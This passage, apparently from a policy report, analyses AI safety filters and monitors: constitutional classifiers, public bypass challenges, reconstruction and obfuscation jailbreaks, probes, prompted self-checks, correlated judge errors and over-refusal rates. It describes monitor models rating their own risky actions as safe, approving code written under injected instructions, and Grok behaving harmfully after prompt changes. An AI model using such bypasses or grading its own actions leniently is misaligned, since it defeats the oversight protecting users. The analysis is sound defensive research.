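The drawbacks looked modest. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from token counts and Anthropic's prices that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer users.

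The 4.4% is the miss rate for a fixed collection of machine-made attacks. It doesn't measure how likely a determined person is to get through, because that person can look at each refusal and try something else. A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a better idea of that likelihood. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions, after roughly 3,700 hours of combined effort. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal bypass.

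The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have patched them. Even so, a filter that blocks over 95% of a test set lasted less than a week against a motivated crowd, a weakness that a law based on the percentage alone would not have accounted for.

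### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. In a reconstruction attack, a term from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the user scatters pieces of a prohibited question through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and tells the model to assemble and answer it. The input classifier therefore never receives the question in one piece. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the text that reaches the output classifier could pass for a recipe.

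These tricks also make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. A user who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive incorrect chemistry information. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

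The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It can recognise that a text about food flavourings is in code because it also sees the instruction that defined the code. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read every answer as well as every question.

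### A cheap screen in front of an expensive one

To save compute, Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a cascade, as in OpenAI's monitor for Astra. A classifier that uses little compute screens the traffic and passes what it flags to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the negative examples. Since a flag at the first stage only leads to a second check, that stage can have a high false positive rate without annoying anyone. But it must miss little, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

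In the final version, the first stage isn't a separate language model at all. It is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each of these internal numbers by a learned weight, adds the results together and converts the sum into a probability:

p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, to show how much computation a probe saves. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

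Like any classifier of unfinished text, such a probe is difficult to train because the label applies to the whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges start innocently. Suppose two conversations have the same opening, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the opening low without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

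When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The system then adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the result with a threshold. Combining them helps because their errors are less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also cites research in which probes defended better than language models against ciphers specifically. This may be because a model has to work out what a coded message means before it can answer.

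A probe works only on the model it was trained on. When a developer releases a new model, it has to train a new probe, and test results for the old probe don't carry over. An outside company or regulator can't build a probe without access to the model's internal computations.

### How much better is the successor?

The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues report for four designs. A bypass counts as serious if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

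| Design | Computation, with the first design as 100% | Serious bypasses found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. That figure isn't in the paper, but it is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

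How much the refusal rate improved depends on which design the final system is compared with. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system typically scores live traffic without acting on it. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500. Anthropic describes this as 0.05% of harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, the paper's figure is a share of all queries, so some of the 500 may have been correct detections. The paper's table lists the previous design's refusal rate as 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

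The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the first design's rate, 198,000 of them would produce three or four serious bypasses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and payments also weren't the same throughout. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a universal bypass of the final system. No one in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but all of them work for the company whose product they tested.

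### Fixed lists of harms

Anthropic has to retrain its classifier whenever it edits the constitution. Many classifiers that anyone can download also need retraining to change their list of harms, which was chosen by someone other than the user. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) places Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3 in this group, but lists the newer Llama Guard 4 as able to take some direction from its prompt.

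As OpenAI points out, a traditional classifier never receives the policy it enforces and has to infer it from labelled examples. If a legislature widens the definition of sexual exploitation, for example, somebody has to relabel the old examples, find new ones, retrain the classifier and test it. Every company that downloaded an open-weight classifier must also install the new version.

A regulator would need to allow time for all this before a new definition takes effect. In return, it would get some stability, because a fixed classifier that passed a test in March is still the same in June unless the operator has replaced it or moved the threshold.

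### Classifiers that read the policy

Prompted judges such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoid the retraining, as does CoPE, a smaller model from the company Zentropi. It is hard to make sure that these models follow the written policy rather than a general notion of what is offensive.

CoPE's developers addressed this by training it on conflicting labels for the same texts. For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote one moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also wrote versions that differed in a single definition, for example by removing one protected group. They then labelled the same texts under all of these policies. Because a given text was prohibited under one policy and allowed under another, the model had to use the policy's wording and couldn't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

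Their tests suggest that this worked, at least in English. They report F1 scores, which are high only if a filter catches most prohibited items and most of the items it flags are prohibited. On their own hate-speech test, CoPE scored 91%, compared with 80% for ShieldGemma and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a hate-speech test that other researchers made, the three scored 84%, 82% and 83%, respectively. CoPE's large advantage therefore appeared on policies of the kind it was trained to read, and nearly disappeared on an outside test of a familiar harm. This is roughly what one should expect, because reading the policy is most useful when the policy is unusual or new.

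OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models. When the company gave the larger model several policies at once, it got every verdict right for only 46.3% of texts. This measure is strict, because one wrong verdict makes the whole text count as a failure. With ten policies and unrelated errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about 48%. But a company with a law for each country and a policy for each harm needs every verdict to be right.

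Sharma and colleagues also found that trained filters worked better than prompted ones. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter, with and without worked examples. Their trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks with fewer extra refusals and less computation. The comparison covers only chemical weapons and models from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer prompted filters.

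For a regulator, a policy-reading classifier has the advantage that it can be updated sooner after a change in the law, but its test results also go out of date sooner. Each edit to the policy creates a filter that nobody has tested, and Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which small changes in a prompt's wording made general models' verdicts inconsistent. OpenAI says that it often launches products with stricter policies and adjusts them later, so a test from launch week may not describe the filter in use months later. The regulator can read the policy itself, but it should be more careful with the explanations that gpt-oss-safeguard writes for its verdicts, because OpenAI warns that they can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

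### What a legal term loses on the way

Both kinds of classifier need someone to convert the law into examples or a precise policy that a machine can apply. Some legal criteria can't be converted because they depend on facts outside the text being classified. CoPE's developers deliberately left out any criterion that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended, because neither can be determined from the text alone. But defamation usually depends on whether a statement is true, and many offences depend on intent. A "defamation" classifier built this way would flag damaging statements about people even if they were accurate.

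*AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes a filter relevant to the European ban on non-consensual intimate images. Willner built it in about an hour with CoPE's technology to catch requests to undress or sexualise real people. He co-founded Zentropi and has an interest in the result, and he says he tested the filter only on the examples from X that he used to build it. He argues that platforms that fail to stop such requests have chosen not to, which is persuasive for blunt requests like "undress her".

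However, his filter's definition differs from the European law's. The filter flags requests to edit an existing photograph of a real person. The ban could also cover a picture of a celebrity whom the user names without uploading anything, and it exempts images made with consent, which the filter has no information about. So even if the filter applied its own definition perfectly, it would miss some prohibited requests and block some lawful ones. Neither kind of mistake would lower an accuracy figure measured against that definition.

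CoPE's method requires policies precise enough that different readers reach the same verdict, with an agreement score of at least 0.9. The developers had a language model reword each policy, labelled the same texts under both wordings and examined the disagreements. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the labels agreed. This is a good way to find ambiguity, but a company can't rewrite a statute that prohibits "unhealthy" information or requires "reasonable" measures. It has to write a clearer policy of its own and enforce that. Whoever drafts the policy therefore decides in advance the hard cases that a court would otherwise decide one at a time, after hearing arguments from both sides.

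In Anthropic's method, a language model writes synthetic examples of requests in each category, so the classifier learns that model's interpretation of the categories. Earlier training can also affect what a classifier blocks. Sharma and colleagues got worse results when they built classifiers from a version of Claude that already had safety training. They suspect that such a model retains a notion of harm that differs from the constitution's, perhaps treating all talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

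The conversion can also add prohibitions. Anthropic's input classifier has instructions to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message says, and any conversation too garbled to understand, because the filter can't check text it can't read. A student who invents a secret alphabet with a chatbot hasn't violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a count of blocked "chemical weapons" requests could include that conversation.

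## Can a model be instructed to police itself?

Training a filter takes labelled examples, computing power and people to test the result. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may have none of these, but it can always write instructions for the model. Suppose a garden supplier wants its customer chatbot never to explain how to turn fertiliser into an explosive. It could have its existing model apply this rule in any of three ways.

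The simplest is to put the rule in the system prompt:

> You answer questions for customers of a garden supplier. Never explain how to make an explosive, whatever reason the customer gives.

This adds almost no computation, because the model reads two extra sentences and still writes only one answer. The rule can also improve the answer rather than just block it, for example by leading the model to explain safe storage. However, the model never produces a separate verdict that software could act on, so if it writes the recipe, the customer receives it.

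The supplier could add a follow-up question. Once the model has drafted an answer, and before the customer sees it, the software continues the same conversation:

> Reread your draft. Would it help someone make an explosive? Answer YES or NO.

The software can now withhold the draft if the verdict is YES. However, the supplier pays for a second call to the model on every message, and the customer can't watch the answer appear word by word. The model also still has the customer's message in its context, including any trick that produced the bad draft.

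Finally, the supplier could send the draft to a fresh copy of the same model in a new conversation:

> Here is an answer that a shop's chatbot wrote. Would it help someone make an explosive? Answer YES or NO.

This also takes a second call, though a shorter one, since the copy doesn't read the whole conversation. A role-play in the customer's message can't mislead the copy directly, because the copy never receives that message. For the same reason, the copy may not recognise a recipe that the customer asked the model to write in code. This weakness led Anthropic to build a classifier that judges question and answer together. The fresh copy is an ordinary prompted judge, except that it has the same parameters as the model it checks.

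### The experiments of 2023

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of putting a rule in the prompt, in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They placed each user's message between two reminders, which told the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT" and not to generate harmful or misleading content. They took 76 bypass prompts from a public website and dropped 18, nearly all because they worked too rarely on an unprotected ChatGPT. They combined each of the remaining 58 with ten harmful requests, such as writing malware or fake news, and ran the resulting 580 attacks five times on each of four models.

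| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the reminder | With the reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

The first three results are impressive for three sentences of text. But the same text that stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks on GPT-4 did little for Vicuna, an open-weight model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety training. The Vicuna result is probably the most useful one for a regulator. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder only works if earlier training has given the model something to be reminded of. If they are right, a prompt can't replace a safeguard that the model's developer hasn't built.

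The reminder also did less against some attacks than others. The researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal people's email addresses. With an ordinary bypass prompt, the reminder cut the success rate for one group of addresses from 63% to 21%. With a longer prompt that included a fake message in which ChatGPT seemed to have already agreed to break its rules, the rate fell only from 93% to 80%. The reminder worked fairly well against two attacks that told the model to ignore outside instructions, but their success rate depended on the attacker's exact wording.

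The reminder made little difference to the quality of the answers on most ordinary tasks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which tests defences for a newer type of language model, still uses this reminder as a point of comparison and keeps the word "ChatGPT" in it.

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fresh copy of a model could detect harmful answers. The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 model, then asked a new instance of one of the models whether each answer was harmful. Each model caught 49 of its own 50 harmful answers (98%). The researchers describe this as reducing the success of attacks to "virtually 0", but with so few answers the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. They also picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 by hand, so the test contained few of the borderline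 cases that a real check would be more likely to get wrong.

The rate of false alarms depended on whether the question came before or after the text. Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers when the question came first, including one that explained how to open a spreadsheet, and 9% when it came last. On harmless answers from GPT-3.5, the rates were 80% and 38%. The policy was the same in both versions, and either would have satisfied a rule that merely required a self-check.

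*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) makes the strongest claim for this approach. It tested attacks that add a string of characters to the text to mislead a model. Llama Guard and some commercial filtering services misclassified these texts, while general models given only instructions to evaluate them remained accurate. The paper acknowledges that attacks on self-evaluation exist and that others may find stronger ones. Still, its result is a good reason not to assume that a trained filter always beats a prompted one, even though Anthropic found that trained filters did better against attacks involving chemical weapons.

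### Why an instruction is not an enforced rule

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but the model still computes its answer from both the rule in that prompt and the user's attempt to get around it. The rule makes a prohibited answer less likely but not impossible. By contrast, an ordinary access control, such as a program that checks a password before it opens a file, runs its check regardless of what the file request says.

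In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how far written instructions and built-in controls overlap in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Programmers leave standing instructions for the agent in a plain-text file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as a list of commands that the software blocks whatever the model decides. Yan collected 481 CLAUDE.md files from public repositories in August 2026, searched them for words like "must" and "never", and had a language model pick out 870 security rules.

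The study then examined whether Claude Code already had a control that could enforce each rule without extra programming. Under the strictest standard, a control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, when it was forbidden and who had to approve it. A control that would also block many safe actions didn't count. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages. Yan estimates from their agreed labels that 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%, and the language model's verdicts on all 870 rules gave 16.6%.

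Two of the rules show why the figure is so low. "Do not run rails credentials" names a specific command, which the software can block. "Never commit secrets or tokens" depends on the contents of the files the agent saves, which no built-in control inspects. Other rules failed because they included a condition, such as allowing the agent to publish a package only as part of a release. Consent is a similar condition in the European ban on intimate images.

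The 4.4% does not mean that Claude Code breaks the other 95.6% of rules. Yan didn't run the agent or check whether programmers had switched the controls on or written their own. The keyword search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files that a person read in full. The study establishes that most of these rules rely on the model's interpretation unless someone writes additional code, and that programmers can't tell from the file which ones do. Yan calls the file a "write-only" channel because a programmer who writes a rule there never finds out whether anything will enforce it.

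Such rules can still have a large effect. Yan cites research in which an agent never acted outside its declared scope until the researchers removed one sentence from its instructions, after which it did so 17.1% of the time. Built-in controls aren't perfect either. The same research found that many of the command blocklists that come with such products are fragile.

Ordinary software can enforce part of both the follow-up question and the fresh copy. A model still has to interpret the draft, but once it answers YES, the software can withhold the draft, and nothing in the customer's message can change that step. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the model's verdict is.

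### A model grading its own draft

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that asking a model a follow-up question about its own action can produce a very different verdict from putting nearly the same question to a fresh copy of the model. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as reviewing code and judging whether an agent's action was risky. They kept the action the same and changed only whether it appeared as something the model had just done or as text that a user submitted in a new conversation.

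Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code it had written under the influence of malicious instructions hidden in the files it was working on. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Models also sometimes rated their own actions more harshly, but this was five to ten times less common.

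Models inflated the scores of incorrect code more than those of correct code, which made the scores less useful for telling the two apart. When a model scored code in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen correct piece above a randomly chosen incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave the score in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the score in the same response as the code. Allowing the models to reason for longer did not consistently help.

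Telling a model that it had written a text had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the text, and it was much smaller or absent for texts by people or other models. Evaluators usually test monitors on a fixed collection of such texts, because this takes fewer resources and lets them give every monitor the same questions. Asking a model to judge a text in a follow-up question could therefore work well in the test and considerably worse in use, when the model has to judge its own drafts. An accurate test would have the model write the drafts itself, under attack, and then grade them.

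Asking a fresh copy of the model costs the garden supplier about as much as asking a follow-up question, and it avoids much of this bias. The supplier therefore has little reason to prefer the follow-up unless the verdict depends on the rest of the conversation. Even then, the supplier could paste that conversation into a new one.

### How independent is a second copy?

A model may still favour its own work when it reviews that work in a new conversation. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles and then compare summaries without being told who wrote them. The models preferred their own summaries more often than the other models' verdicts justified. GPT-4 also distinguished its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained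 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for their own work grew roughly in proportion, which suggests that recognition causes the preference but doesn't prove it.

Later work found this effect to be much smaller. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments from four earlier papers and added a control. They found that when a model preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, it usually also preferred another model's equally wrong answer. On average, this explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and it was still large for a few models.

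This is good news for anyone who wants to rank chatbots fairly, but less reassuring for a supplier that uses one copy of a model to check another. If the judge approves a bad answer because it can't detect the fault, it will approve the same answer from any author. Both copies then miss the same faults, and hiding the author's identity won't fix that.

Using a different company's model as the judge should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although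 the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, the more capable models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

The effect on a pair of checks is easy to calculate. Suppose the supplier uses two checks, each of which misses 5% of prohibited answers, and blocks an answer if either one flags it. Together they miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, and 5% if they fail on exactly the same answers. For anything in between, with m as the miss rate of each check and φ as the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the joint miss rate is

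m² + φ · m · (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses (φ) | Joint miss rate | Missed out of 10,000 prohibited answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.24 | 1.39% | 139 |
| 0.39 | 2.10% | 210 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

The two middle values come from measurements of real models used as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models, and of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average of 0.39 even among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither study concerned harmful content, and the correlation between misses on weapon recipes could be higher or lower. But if it is in this range, a company that multiplies its two miss rates will report a combined miss rate that is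 five to nine times too low.

More judges don't solve this. Kohli's models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Human annotators also disagreed on some of these questions, so a unanimous "error" may occasionally be a defensible reading, but that would also be true of many borderline harmful requests.

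Independent checks also raise more false alarms when either one can block an answer. Two checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers will together flag 9.75% of them if their errors are independent, but only 5% if their errors are identical. The supplier wants checks that miss different harmful answers but wrongly flag the same harmless ones, and there's no obvious way to get both.

A second copy of the model can still be useful, because writing an answer and judging one are different tasks. A trick that works on the first may fail on the second, as Phute and colleagues' results suggest. But how often both checks miss the same attack has to be measured by testing them on the same attacks, since it can't be calculated from two separate test reports.

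### Quick to write and quick to undo

Prompts have practical advantages despite the engineering objections. A company can edit a prompt within minutes to address a new harm, whereas a trained classifier needs new examples and another round of testing. Small companies can afford to use prompts. An inspector can read a prompt and see at once whether it covers the harm the law addresses, which is impossible with a classifier's parameters. Policy-reading classifiers share some of these advantages, but they require a company to run a separate model.

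Anyone who can edit a model's prompt can remove a protection written there as quickly as it was added. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI, Grok's developer, said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. According to the company, the change told the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

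In July 2025, after xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update had been active for 16 hours, and the underlying model had not changed. According to the company, the harmful instructions included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct and reflecting the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Neither is an instruction to praise Hitler, and someone inspecting them in advance might well have approved them. Their effect depended on how the model weighed them against its other instructions and the extremist posts it was replying to.

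A company can also switch off a trained filter quickly, but someone has to change the filter itself to do it. A safety rule in a prompt can stop working even when no one has edited it, because someone added a sentence about tone elsewhere in the prompt.

### What a law would get

Some laws already leave room for this kind of compliance. A provider could cite the prompt guardrails mentioned in the recital to the European ban on intimate images, and an operator of companion chatbots in New York or California might cite a paragraph in its system prompt. China's standard leaves less room because it requires tools such as keywords and classifiers for user input.

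If a regulator accepted a system prompt as sufficient, an inspector could confirm that the prohibition was there on the day of the visit, which would be some evidence of what the company intended. But the regulator wouldn't know how many prohibited answers the prompt prevents. Xie and colleagues' reminder stopped 77% of otherwise successful attacks on one model and 20% on another, so a law couldn't rely on the wording alone. A company could move its chatbot to a cheaper model, keep every word of the prompt and lose most of the protection while still appearing to comply. Critics of overly specific rules worry about this kind of box-ticking.

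A system prompt also produces no record of when the model acts on it. An operator whose only measure is an instruction to mention a crisis line would have to search its chatbot's answers afterwards to count the crisis referrals it must report to California each year.

A law could achieve more by requiring a separate verdict on each message, even from a fresh copy of the same model. This would take one extra call per message, but software could act on the verdict and log it, and a tester could count the misses. The test result would apply only to the model and prompts tested, so the company would need to repeat the test after changing either. Retesting would reduce the speed that makes prompts attractive, although a company could still make an urgent correction first and test it afterwards.

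## How often are these filters wrong, and what do the error rates mean in use?

If a company logs its filter's verdict on every message, a tester can count how many prohibited messages the filter misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Published counts vary widely, even for a single filter, because they depend on which messages the tester chose.

### Chemists meet more refusals than other users

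Anthropic's 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also tested them on harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The error rate for everyday chemistry questions fell in between. Claude itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry queries from the WildChat collection, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. If these errors were independent, someone who asked 20 chemistry questions a week would have a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block each week, compared with 7% at the general rate. Few users are chemists, so their higher rate has little effect on the average.

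Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the expertise to recognise advanced but harmless material. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink if companies pay for more computation. The breadth of the policy probably matters too. A version that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

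Filters can also wrongly flag security researchers who write about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, because they often use words typical of these attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts containing such words. A filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of prompts with three. Those percentages represent only two and 12 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but two other filters also flagged more prompts as the number of such words increased. Two of the filters tested flagged none of the prompts, so these errors aren't inevitable.

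Wrongful flags can also add up against one person where companies restrict or suspend repeat offenders. If a company counted flags instead of confirmed violations, a toxicologist who often asks about poisons for work could be mistaken for a repeat offender.

### 85% accuracy with a 54% false positive rate

A filter can have high accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) and still make one type of error too often to be usable. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that reviews the actions of AI agents and can also judge harmful content. On 11,909 content-safety cases, its accuracy was 85.20%. It missed only 1.76% of the unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 54.31% of the safe ones.

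All three figures can be true only if about 75% of the test cases were unsafe. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8,800 | 160 | 8,960 |
| Safe | 1,600 | 1,350 | 2,950 |

The classifier was right about 8,800 unsafe cases and 1,350 safe ones, or 85% of the total. A filter that flagged every message would have been right about 75%. If only 5% of messages were unsafe, as in the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the same two error rates would give an accuracy of 48%.

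On cybersecurity cases, Jev-Guard had the opposite weakness: it flagged only 3.19% of the safe cases but missed 21.17% of the unsafe ones. Its accuracy was still 93.77%, because only about 17% of the cases were unsafe.

Hu and colleagues note in an appendix that the mix of cases hides the false positives on content, but the abstract reports 93.72% accuracy on a different selection of 7,033 cases across four fields. Accuracy on individual content datasets ranged from 43% to 100%. A company could therefore truthfully report almost any of these figures to a regulator who asked only for "accuracy".

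### Eighteen filters on one dataset

Comparisons are fairer when someone other than the filters' developers tests all the filters on the same material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters that anyone can download on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. F1 scores ranged from 39.91% for Meta's first Llama Guard to 91.17% for the larger version of PolyGuard.

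A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored about 73% on this test, because more than half of the prompts were unsafe. Six of the 18 filters scored lower, including Llama Guard 4 and both versions of Google's ShieldGemma. A filter with a low score may still be useful, because its developer may have trained it on a narrower list of harms than the test used, or set its threshold to avoid false alarms. ShieldGemma, for instance, was one of the two filters that flagged none of the harmless prompts containing suspicious words. Still, all 18 would satisfy a law that required only "a classifier".

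The highest scores may also be inflated. Three AI models labelled the prompts by majority vote, so a filter that shared their mistakes would get credit for them. This may affect the three Qwen3Guard filters, because one of the labelling models was a Qwen model. The safe prompts also came from real conversations and the unsafe ones from a separate test collection, so a filter could gain some points by recognising the style of each source.

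Most of the filters did best on prompts and worst on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The top score for judging reasoning was 84.26%. Some models wrote out dangerous methods in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, so a service that shows users the reasoning needs to check it separately.

Filters can also do much worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter with the highest overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of 145 new ones. Some of the public prompts may have been in its training data, or the new ones may have been harder. In either case, a buyer who relied on the 91% figure would have greatly overestimated the filter's accuracy on prompts like the new ones.

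Even in a fair comparison, the filter with the better average accuracy may be the wrong one for a particular use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared two versions of a safety classifier, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers immediately. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the researchers set each version to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless items, the version with reasoning caught 13.8% of harmful items and the version without it caught 40.0%. A company with millions of customers would need a false positive rate of 1% or lower, so it should compare filters at that rate.

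### Languages other than English

Filters can miss harmful text or block harmless text in languages other than English. Developers often have fewer examples in those languages and rely on translations from English. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a classifier trained on badly balanced examples can learn to score text as more "unsafe" merely because it uses a non-Latin script, and so flag harmless Arabic or Hindi text. HaloGuard's developers added training data to correct this and measured false positives and misses separately for each language.

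Of the 18 filters that Wu and colleagues compared, 17 had higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts than on English ones. F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which may have differed between the two languages. The result still counts against a general weakness in Chinese, and the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that filters work best in English.

Research on the models' own refusals, without a separate filter, is also mixed. A multilingual testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap depended on the type of harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A company therefore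 has to measure the error rate in Swahili directly, because it can't get it by applying a standard correction to the English rate.

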